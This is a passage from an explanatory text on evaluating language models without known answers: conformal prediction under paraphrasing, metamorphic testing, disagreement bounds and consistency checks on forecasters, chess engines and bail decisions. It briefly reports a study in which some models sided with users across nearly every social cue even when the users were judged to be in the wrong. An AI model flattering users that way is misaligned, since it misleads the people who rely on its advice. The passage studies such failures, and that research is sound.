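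The scores remain exchangeable if the paraphraser satisfies a condition called distributional closedness. This means that whenever the paraphraser can turn a question x into a paraphrase x′, it is as likely to produce any given wording from x′ as from x.

For example, suppose the paraphraser turns a question's original wording O into A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 1/4. The condition requires it to produce A, B and C with these same probabilities when the input is A, B or C.

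1. For a calibration question, the system rewords O and gets A, B or C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.
2. A new question has already gone through the paraphraser once, so it arrives as A, B or C. The system rewords it again. By the condition, it gets A, B or C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, whichever of them arrived.
3. The six paraphrases, together with the correct answer, therefore have the same distribution for new questions as for calibration questions.
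4. The score of the correct answer depends only on the paraphrases and that answer, so the scores are exchangeable and the coverage guarantee holds.

So applying the paraphraser to all the data, including new questions that someone has already reworded, restores exchangeability.

### Paraphrasers that fail the condition

Suppose a paraphraser always halves the length of a text. It turns a 40-word request into a 20-word one, and a second pass cuts that to 10 words. The calibration scores then come from 20-word versions and the scores of new questions from 10-word versions. Even if every version keeps the full meaning, the model may do worse on the shorter ones, and coverage may fall below the target.

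A program that reaches the shortest form in a single step satisfies the condition. For example, it might turn every version of the teacher's request into the same sorted list of friendships, which a second pass would leave unchanged. Such a program is a reduction, so the whole system is a translated predictor that outputs the same set for every wording.

The condition fails for a paraphraser that turns "keep all friends apart" into "keep most friends apart" in 5% of cases and never reverses the change. After one pass, 5% of the calibration paraphrases have the wrong meaning, compared with 9.75% of the paraphrases of new questions, which have gone through two passes.

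But a paraphraser can satisfy the condition even if it completely destroys the meaning of a request. Suppose it replaces every request with "How many groups?" and drops the list of friendships. A second pass changes nothing, so distributional closedness holds exactly and the coverage guarantee is valid. But the model receives the same text for every list and gives the same probabilities each time, so the system must output one fixed set that is large enough to contain the correct answer for 80% of all lists. How informative the sets are depends on how much of the question the paraphraser keeps.

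Real paraphrasers are unlikely to satisfy the closedness condition exactly. In their experiments, Xin and colleagues used one procedure to reword the new questions and another to generate the six paraphrases. The first keeps only one sentence ending in a question mark and, if an attempt fails, retries with a 20-word limit. A question could therefore lose facts stated in its earlier sentences. They acknowledge that closedness has not been established for this pair of procedures.

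They also prove an approximate version. If the paraphrases of x and those of x′ differ by ε on average in total variation distance, coverage changes by at most 6ε when the system uses six paraphrases. To keep the change below one percentage point, ε must be below about 0.0017. This distance compares exact texts, so it is close to 1 for a paraphrasing program that rarely produces the same sentence from two different inputs. The bound then exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so coverage has to be measured.

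### Coverage on seven benchmarks

Xin and colleagues used seven multiple-choice benchmarks with 10,000 questions each, 3,000 of them for calibration and 3,000 for testing. Every question had six options, and the target coverage was 90%. The probabilities came from a small neural network trained to predict the correct option from the internal activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. Each table cell gives the coverage, followed by the average number of options in the set. The last column uses Qwen's own probabilities for the wording it receives, without the trained network or the six paraphrases.

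| Benchmark | No rewording | All reworded | Only test questions reworded | Qwen's own probabilities, only test questions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.9%, 2.05 | 89.9%, 2.19 | 92.1%, 2.26 | 90.1%, 2.55 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 91.3%, 1.25 | 91.5%, 1.25 | 92.2%, 1.31 | 88.6%, 1.62 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 90.5%, 1.44 | 90.2%, 1.37 | 93.2%, 1.56 | 89.2%, 1.69 |
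| HaluDial (dialogue) | 92.7%, 1.55 | 90.4%, 1.36 | 95.9%, 1.70 | 91.4%, 3.36 |
| HaluSum (summaries) | 95.1%, 1.00 | 90.5%, 1.08 | 94.2%, 1.00 | 88.7%, 2.66 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 90.0%, 2.23 | 89.9%, 2.17 | 89.6%, 2.02 | 87.7%, 2.50 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 91.7%, 3.34 | 90.5%, 3.52 | 90.8%, 3.52 | 85.0%, 3.99 |

With samples of this size, chance alone can move the measured coverage by about 1.5 points in either direction. The 95.1% for HaluSum is well above that range because the system outputs the most probable option whenever the set would otherwise be empty. Its coverage therefore cannot fall below its accuracy, which is about 95% on HaluSum.

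Another comparison in the paper makes the method look better than it is. When the team used 1 minus Qwen's probability as the score, the sets for HaluDial contained 5.72 of the six options on average, even without rewording. With the negative logarithm of the probability, which the last column uses, they contained 3.38. Both scores rank the options in the same order, so they should produce the same sets. Rounding 1 minus the probability probably erases very small probabilities, which creates ties.

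According to the table, which comes from a single random seed, paraphrase-aware scores keep their coverage when only the test questions are reworded. A second experiment in the same paper, which averaged three seeds and kept the threshold from the original questions fixed, is less favourable. Coverage after rewording was 85.5% on MMLU, 87.6% on HaluDial, 89.1% on CosmosQA, 89.5% on HellaSwag and 93.1% on HaluSum. The shortfall on MMLU is too large to be chance.

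Coverage depends on how many scores cross the threshold, not on how much the scores change overall. Of these five benchmarks, HaluDial had the largest overall shift in the scores of correct answers, but its coverage fell by only 2.7 points. On MMLU the overall shift was less than half as large, but more of the scores were close to the threshold, and coverage fell by 4.5 points.

The experiments also provide direct evidence that the closedness condition fails in them. The team tested a simpler score that averages Qwen's own probabilities over the paraphrases. This score also depends only on the paraphrases and the answer, so its coverage would have held if the closedness condition had been met. But when the team reworded only the test questions, coverage fell from 90.0% to 81.8% on MedQA and from 90.4% to 84.8% on MMLU.

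The full method's better results must therefore come mainly from the trained network. A breakdown by Xin and colleagues supports this. It is averaged over five benchmarks and covers the setting in which only the test questions are reworded. The last column counts the options that enter or leave the set when the wording changes.

| Source of the probabilities | Coverage | Options in the set | Options that change |
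|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Qwen's own, average over six paraphrases | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Network trained on original wordings, one wording | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Network trained on paraphrases as well, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| The same network, average over six paraphrases | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The network alone more than halves the size of the sets. Averaging over paraphrases then makes the sets slightly smaller and reduces the changes by about a sixth, but the system takes 23 to 83 times as long to answer. For most purposes, training a network on labelled examples looks like the better choice.

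### What average coverage does not promise

Coverage of 90% is an average over questions. The sets could contain the correct answer for all of the easiest 80% of questions but for only half of the rest. A teacher with an unusually tangled friendship list might then have a 50% chance of getting a set that includes the correct answer. No method can guarantee exact coverage for each question from a limited sample without further assumptions about the distribution.

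Guarantees for groups of questions are possible, much as multicalibration extends calibration to groups. Xin and colleagues also tested a version of conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each cluster of similar questions. They grouped the questions in several ways, which gave 168 clusters in total. Measured coverage was below 85% in 13 of them, most of them small, and this was a larger shortfall than chance would explain.

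The guarantee also assumes that the paraphraser picks the new wording at random, but a user may choose it deliberately. Suppose each wording of a question has a 10% chance of producing a set without the correct answer. If these failures are independent, someone who tries ten wordings has a 65% chance of finding at least one failure. If the same questions fail in every wording, that chance stays at 10%. If each question fails in exactly one of its ten wordings, the chance is 100%. Average coverage is 90% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

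Xin and colleagues' worst-case score, which takes the highest of the six scores instead of their average, is only a partial defence. It raised average coverage from about 90% to 93% when test questions were reworded, with somewhat larger sets. But the system still generates the six paraphrases from the user's wording, so a carefully chosen wording can influence all of them.

A developer who knows which wordings are available can do better by calibrating on all of them. For each calibration question, the developer generates ten wordings, computes the correct answer's score in each, keeps the highest, and sets the threshold from these highest scores. If the ten wordings of a new question come from the same generator, its highest score is exchangeable with those of the calibration questions. Coverage will then reach the target whichever of the ten the user picks, even if the user knows the correct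 answer, because the score in the chosen wording can't exceed the highest. The prediction sets will be larger, and the guarantee doesn't cover an eleventh wording written by the user.

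## What can inconsistent answers prove when the right answer is unknown?

Calibration tests and conformal prediction need some questions with known answers. An evaluator who has none can still ask a model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. If the model answers yes to a question and no to a rewording with the same meaning, one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

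### Testing software without an answer key

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. They call a method for deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when the available one is impractical to use. For example, to confirm that a route across a large road network is the shortest, a tester might have to compare it with every other route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

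In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new tests from tests a program had already passed, which testers usually ignored. They suggested two such tests for a program that finds shortest routes.

- If every road is two-way, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. This is an invariance, because the correct answer must stay the same.
- If the program's route from x to y passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the whole. Here the answers must change in a predictable way.

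Suppose the program outputs 34 for the whole trip, but 20 and 11 for the two parts. At least one of the three numbers is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing any of the true distances.

A later review with the same main title, by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), gives the formal definition. Let f be the function that returns the correct answer to each input. A metamorphic relation is a rule R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) about two or more inputs and their correct answers that necessarily holds for f. To test a program, one checks whether the rule still holds when the program's outputs replace the correct answers.

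The teacher's grouping problem has relations of both kinds. Renaming the students leaves the smallest number of groups unchanged. Adding a student who is friends with everyone raises that number by one, because the new student needs a group of their own.

Simple relations can find faults that other methods miss. According to the 2018 review, metamorphic testing revealed new faults in three of seven programs that researchers had used as standard test subjects for twenty years. Another team found over 100 faults in two popular C compilers with a single relation.

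### What disagreement proves

Suppose a model answers each question in two wordings that have the same correct answer. Whenever the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. If they differ on a fraction d of the pairs, the error rates for the two wordings add up to at least d, so their average is at least d/2. A model whose answers differ on 30% of the pairs therefore has an average error rate of at least 15%. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) derives the same inequality for two separately trained classifiers.

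The bound does not show how the errors are divided between the two wordings. The model could be right every time on one and wrong 30% of the time on the other.

With more wordings, the evaluator can count the answers that differ from the most common one, and at least that many are wrong. If a model is asked for the smallest number of groups in five wordings and answers 3, 3, 3, 2 and 4, at most three answers are right, so the error rate on that question is at least 40%.

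A slightly stronger bound holds for yes/no questions if both wordings are independent random draws from the same paraphraser. Madani, Pennock and Flake proved it in *Co-Validation* for two models trained on separate random samples, and the algebra is the same here. If the model is wrong on a fraction e of the wordings of some question, two random wordings get different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). Averaging over questions shows that the overall error rate is at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, where d is the overall disagreement rate. For d = 30%, that is 18.4% instead of 15%.

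Both bounds assume that the rewording preserved the correct answer. If it changed the answer in a fraction a of the pairs, a mistake is certain in only a fraction d − a of the pairs, and the first bound becomes (d − a)/2. At the 4.2% rate of unfaithful rewordings in Sayeedi and colleagues' sample, 30% disagreement would prove an average error rate of at least 12.9%, rather than 15%.

The corresponding result for probabilities is an exact equation. Suppose a model assigns probability p to an event under one wording and q under another.

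1. Let m be the average of p and q, and let h be half their difference. Then p = m + h and q = m − h.
2. If the outcome is y (1 or 0), the two squared errors are (m − y + h)² and (m − y − h)².
3. When we average them, the terms that contain h only once cancel, which leaves (m − y)² + h².
4. The first term is the squared error of the averaged probability m. The second, h², equals (p − q)²/4.

The average Brier score of the two answers is therefore at least (p − q)²/4, and replacing both answers with their average lowers the score by exactly that amount, whatever the outcome. The table shows this for answers of 0.5 and 0.7.

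| Outcome | Squared error of 0.5 | Squared error of 0.7 | Average of the two | Squared error of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The difference between the last two columns is 0.01 in both rows. This is a very weak lower bound on the Brier score, since even a forecaster who knows that an event has a 0.6 chance scores 0.24 on average. But the same algebra works with the true chance in place of the outcome, so 0.01 is also a lower bound on the average regret of the two answers. Their average regret is exactly 0.01 if the true chance is 0.6.

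### What averaging over wordings gains

The equation also holds for any number of answers. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who showed in 1994 that the squared error of an average equals the average squared error minus the spread of the individual answers around their mean. The spread is never negative, so averaging a model's probabilities over several paraphrases cannot give a worse Brier score than the average of the paraphrases' own scores. It can still give a worse score than the best wording. In the table, if the answer is yes, the second wording alone scores 0.09, while the averaged probability scores 0.16.

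This guarantee does not require independent errors, unlike the vote over paraphrases discussed earlier. Voting made one of the imaginary models worse because it was wrong on most wordings of its hard questions. If the system instead outputs the share of wordings that received a yes, the Brier score falls from 0.10 to about 0.06. The majority is still usually wrong on the hard questions, but the system's answers to them are less confident.

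Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few answers. If the answers to a question are independent draws with variance v, averaging k of them lowers the expected score by v(1 − 1/k). Averaging two answers gives half of the possible gain, five gives 80% and ten gives 90%. The results in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system that forecasts world events, fit this pattern. Averaging repeated forecasts of a question clearly improved the Brier score, but with diminishing returns after a handful, and the team settled on ten.

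The gain from combining answers depends on how much they differ, which limits what paraphrasing a question to a single model can achieve. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts from a pool of five models, using 113 questions about events in 2025. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but excluding it lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale from 0 (always answering 50%) to 100 (perfect foresight). Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because those two models' forecasts were so similar. The team reports no confidence intervals, so the exact figures are uncertain.

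Averaging often improves calibration too. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) asks a language model the same multiple-choice question in several wordings and uses the share of wordings that produce the most common answer as the confidence. This made the confidence much better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports lower calibration error for robot-control models after averaging over 20 rephrasings of an instruction.

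The equation does not guarantee this, however, because averaging can spoil perfect calibration. Suppose the correct answer is yes half the time, and a model outputs either 0.8 or 0.2 under each of two wordings. Its outputs are calibrated for each wording, and its errors are independent given the outcome. When both outputs are 0.8, their average is also 0.8, but the answer is yes 94% of the time. Averaging still improves the Brier score, from 0.16 to 0.13.

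### Why agreement proves so little

A model that always gives the same answer to both wordings of a question can have any error rate from 0 to 100%, because both answers can be wrong in the same way. Madani and colleagues give the extreme case of a learner that always outputs the same label, so its answers always match, however often they are wrong.

A test that requires the answer to change can expose a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose the task is to find the fewest groups that students can be split into so that no two friends share a group. A model that outputs 2 for every list of friendships passes when the students are renamed, but fails when a student who is friends with everyone joins, because the correct answer rises by one. A model whose answers are always one too high passes both tests. To catch it, the evaluator needs at least one known answer, such as the fact that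 students with no friendships among them fit into one group.

A program's answers can satisfy a relation on every possible input and still be almost all wrong. The self-corrector for 7x modulo 101 relied on the formula f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). A program that computes 8x modulo 101 also satisfies this formula for every x and r, but it is wrong on all 100 inputs other than x = 0.

A consistency check can prove that a model makes mistakes, but without further assumptions, passing one puts no upper limit on the model's error rate. Only data with known answers can show whether consistent models tend to be more accurate in practice.

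### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) was among the first papers to propose these checks for models that may be more capable than their human judges. People cannot grade such a model's individual decisions, but they can notice when two of them contradict each other. Others had already tested Go programs on equivalent boards, but they relied on a stronger examiner to judge whether the boards were equivalent.

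In their chess experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and they compared its ratings of positions that must have the same value.

- Board symmetry: without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. The team made seven such changes to each position and recorded the largest difference.
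- Recommended move: if the engine's recommended move really is the best, playing it should leave the rating almost unchanged.
- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after it.
- Mirroring: swapping the positions of White and Black leaves an equivalent game.

The counts below are approximate, since the paper gives rounded percentages.

| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
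|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 40,400 | 1,200 | 180 |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 78,000 | 800 | 120 |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 25,200 | 200 | 40 |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 1,600 | 40 | under 40 |

When two ratings of equivalent positions differ by more than 0.5, at least one is off by more than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move was a blunder.

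Such failures are rare, and a deeper search reduces them only slowly. Eight times as much search cut their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the inconsistency found up to nine times as many large differences as random sampling. Failure rates among positions selected this way don't apply to ordinary games.

In the forecasting experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered questions about future events. The table shows how many question sets had a "strong" violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

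| Check | Question sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 1 | 175 | 92 | 19 |
| Four wordings must get the same probability | 104 | 32 | 13 |
| Sports records and running totals must move in one direction over the years | 50 | 21 | 8 |
| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 35 | 30 |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). Fluri and colleagues conclude from the last row that complex checks could keep revealing failures as models improve, but the rows use different scales. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. If three of the four probabilities are 0.5 and the fourth is 0.6, the products differ by 0.05, which is enough. For an event and its opposite,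 the two probabilities must add up to a number more than 0.2 away from 1.

The violations also prove less about accuracy than their number might suggest. When the models forecast both an event and its opposite, the two implied probabilities of the event differed by an average of 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4. By the equation above, averaging the two probabilities would lower the Brier score by at least 0.029 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.0025 for GPT-4. GPT-4's forecasts may have been much less accurate than 0.0025 indicates, but an average discrepancy of 0.10 is too small to prove that.

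Randomness explains only a small part of the results. Asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as rewording it did. Asking GPT-4 to consider the opposite question first reduced the violations in the first row from 19 to 5, but violations rose from 13 to 18 for rewording and from 30 to 35 for Bayes' rule. These increases are small enough to be chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that training a model to pass one check would help with the others.

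In the bail experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, based on their criminal records. The team then made each record slightly better in five ways and slightly worse in five others. In 78 cases (5%), the decision moved the wrong way at least once, for example when the model approved bail only after a crime was added to the record. Only ten of these cases were reversals between yes and no, while in the rest one of the answers was "undecided". This check relies on a judgment about fairness rather than a hidden correct answer, so the bounds on error rates apply only if one accepts that a worse record can never justify a more lenient decision.

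In 2023, the forecasting models were probably worse than people, so chess was the only real test of a superhuman system. Aitchison and colleagues describe the best AI systems as approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters, so forecasting is now closer to the case Fluri and colleagues had in mind. Later studies have also made the checks far larger and more automated. Fluri and colleagues could filter a few hundred paraphrases by hand, but filtering hundreds of thousands that way is impossible.

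### Half a million tests of language models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. Most require the answer to stay the same after an edit such as a paraphrase, a spelling mistake or an added irrelevant sentence. Others require the answer to change. For example, if a model names the relation between a parent and a child, swapping the two people should reverse the relation.

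The team implemented 36 of the relations in a tool called LLMORPH and ran 561,267 tests on three older models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation being tested. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes, but it varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%.

The source questions came from data sets with known answers, so the team could compare the two methods of finding mistakes. The table shows the percentage of tests with each combination of results. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

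| Task | Relation holds, original answer right | Relation holds, original answer wrong | Relation violated, original answer right | Relation violated, original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | 59 | 23 | 13 | 6 |
| Answering questions about a text | 67 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| Rating how positive a text is | 59 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Naming the relation between two things | 9 | 57 | 4 | 30 |

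The first row is the easiest to interpret because the model chooses among three fixed labels. When the relation held, the original answer was still wrong 28% of the time. The tests flagged only about a fifth of all wrong original answers. But in 13% of the tests, a violation pointed to a probable mistake on the altered input that grading the original answer would have missed. The last row overcounts wrong answers because the data set accepts only one relation where several may be right. For instance, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

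*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool itself. The user supplies a model, a list of texts without answers, the task instructions and a choice of relations. The tool alters each text, runs the model on both versions and lists the pairs that violate the relation. In one example, GPT-4o was asked which geological features glaciers form, and had to answer from a short passage which stated only that the area where a glacier forms is a cirque. It answered "unknown". When the tool added some random spaces, it answered "cirque". The violation proves that one answer is wrong, but a person has to read the passage to see that it does not support "cirque".

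### False alarms

Cho and colleagues examined 967 of the violations by hand (another passage of their paper gives 937) and judged 62% to be genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the text too much or too little. For example, one "misspelling" changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which a model could reasonably fail to understand. Other false alarms occurred because the automatic comparison sometimes failed to recognise that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown". The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

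False alarms weaken the d/2 bound. A violation rate of 18% would prove an average error rate of at least 9% if every violation were genuine. With 62% genuine, the bound falls to about 5.6%. This is a rough estimate, because the team checked the same number of violations for every combination of model, task and relation, although some combinations produced far more violations than others.

Repeating the tests does not filter out the false alarms. The team ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the genuine ones and 23% of the false ones recurred in all ten runs. Among false alarms caused by a badly altered text, 46% recurred every time. If the alteration has changed the question, a model that answers both versions correctly will violate the relation every time.

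An automatic filter may work better. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) accept a rewritten text only if a separate model judges that it and the original imply each other, and if it is not much less natural than the original. They report that human annotators agreed with the filter on most of the texts it accepted. However, one of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to describe a "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a model would be right to rate the second version as less favourable. The study tested only small models, each trained for a single task.

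*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies and shows particularly rapid growth since 2024. Researchers now use metamorphic tests to check for invented facts and unfair treatment of groups, and to test generated code, systems that look up documents, and autonomous agents. They also use language models to propose the relations, rewrite the inputs and run the tests, which saves much manual work but adds a new source of error. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, Hermes 2 produced the more complex rewrites and was also one of the three models under test. If it misinterprets a sentence, it may write a faulty paraphrase and give both versions the same wrong answer, which the test will record as a pass.

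## Does greater consistency mean greater accuracy?

If consistent models tend to be more accurate, an evaluator could use consistency to rank forecasters years before anyone knows the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on questions whose outcomes they could look up.

The team collected two sets of yes/no questions about events in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. The first contains 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. A language model wrote the second set from news articles, and the team used 1,000 of those questions. In the team's tests, fewer than 5% of the recorded outcomes for the news questions were wrong.

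GPT-4o then built groups of logically related questions. For example, given one question about a US law and another about a Canadian policy, it wrote a third about whether both would happen. A language model scored how well the original questions fitted together, to avoid odd combinations such as the value of SpaceX and the rice harvest in Sri Lanka. Another step rejected groups with faulty logic.

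The 15 forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1. Six of the models appear twice, once with a request to reason before answering and once without. Each forecaster received every question separately, and nearly all answered 500 groups of questions for each of ten checks.

### Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

The 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues scored each kind of violation on its own scale, so the sizes of different kinds of violation were hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues instead treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee. A trader who moves the probability of an event from a to b receives ln(b/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss.

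Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

1. The second answer implies a probability of 0.4 for the event, which contradicts the first.
2. The trader moves the event to 0.449 and its negation to 0.551, so that they add up to 1.
3. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.107 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second.
4. If it does not happen, the trader gains 0.096 on the first question and loses 0.086 on the second.

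The profit is about 0.010 either way, and no other prices guarantee more. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, the general formula is

profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Here the two square roots are √0.2 and √0.3, which add up to 0.9949, and the formula gives 0.0102. A profit of 0.01 or more counts as a violation.

The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they allow a profit of 0.057. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference between 1% and 11% matters much more than the difference between 40% and 50%.

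The profit also equals the amount by which the trader's probabilities beat the forecaster's on the logarithmic score, whatever the outcome. Like the disagreement bounds in the previous section, it is a lower bound on how much the forecaster could have improved across the whole group of questions. By this measure, o1-mini violated the negation rule on 58% of the pairs built from the forecasting sites and 52% of those built from the news.

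### Which checks go with accuracy?

For each of the ten rules, the table shows the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
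| Paraphrase | P and a rewording of P are equal | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is at most Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is at most the smaller of P and Q, and at least P + Q − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least the larger of P and Q, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
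| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P times "Q given P" times "R given P and Q" equals "P, Q and R" | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q", weighted by the chances of Q and "not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Forecasters who were more consistent on the conditional check tended to be more accurate on both sets of questions. Consistency on the negation check was correlated with accuracy only on the first set. On the news questions, forecasters who were more consistent on that check were, if anything, less accurate.

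Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters. They also left out any with a Brier score above 0.25, because including them would have made the correlations look better. That leaves at most 14. With 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of −0.36 is compatible with a true value from about −0.75 to 0.21, and a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with one from 0.10 to 0.86. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the forecasters share a model. The conditional check's correlation of 0.92 is much harder to explain by chance, even though it is the highest of ten.

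A second caveat is that more capable models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. The team compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The correlations were 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for questions from the news, not much lower than the correlations between Brier scores and inconsistency on all ten checks together. When inconsistency is measured in standard deviations instead of profit, the correlations for the ten checks rise to 0.85 and 0.66. So consistency may contain some information about forecasting that exam results lack, but the evidence for this comes mainly from a few of the checks.

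Some checks are also easier than others to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes the consequence, and-or, and, and or checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and this inconsistency allows a profit of 0.069. It also fails the double conditional and "but" checks. The three checks it fails have the highest correlations on the news questions, perhaps because cautious forecasters can do well on the other seven by keeping their answers close to 50%.

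A forecaster that is completely certain of one detailed but false story about the future passes all ten checks. Language models can be consistently wrong in less extreme ways. According to Paleka and colleagues, Raj and colleagues found in 2023 that consistency across paraphrases had little or no correlation with accuracy on TruthfulQA. That benchmark's questions are designed to elicit common human falsehoods, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every wording. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) found a similar pattern in personal advice when they gave nine open models the same situations with different social cues, such as a request for reassurance or a claim that others agreed. Some models sided with the user under nearly every cue, even when the situations came from forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

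### Newer models and stock returns

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked it to forecast the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked 14 questions, each in a separate session, covering every range and combination of ranges.

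A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues applied one rule at a time, but Andrews and Sarkar compute the best Dutch book against all 14 answers together, so they catch every contradiction among them. Their measure is the guaranteed profit per unit staked. It equals the smallest x such that changing each answer by at most x could make them all consistent. If the answers give an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, x is 0.05.

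In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone who bets a third of a unit on each part and a third against the combination makes a profit of 0.011 whatever the stock does.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from August 2025, older than several of the leading models in the test, so consistency doesn't simply rise with general ability. But the ranking by consistency closely matched the ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

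That figure is less impressive than it looks, because daily returns are so hard to predict that the models barely differed in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster that always gave the long-run frequency of each range would score about 0.205, in the middle of the models' scores. When no forecaster knows much, some do worse than others mainly because they give erratic probabilities, which also produce contradictions. Random errors of about 0.14 around the best probabilities would raise the Brier score by 0.019, the whole difference between the best and worst models. The correlation could be much weaker on questions where some forecasters know far more than others.

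The evidence is also limited because some of the models may have seen the actual returns during training, which would distort their Brier scores. In addition, only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, while 101 differed clearly in consistency.

Andrews and Sarkar also showed that consistency changes easily. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when it answered all 14 questions in one session, and increased sharply when the request included a remark that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%". Neither change gave the model any real information about the stock. Evaluators comparing two models' consistency therefore have to ask the questions in the same way, and developers who improve consistency by changing the format cannot assume that the forecasts have improved too.

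### Correcting forecasts until they agree

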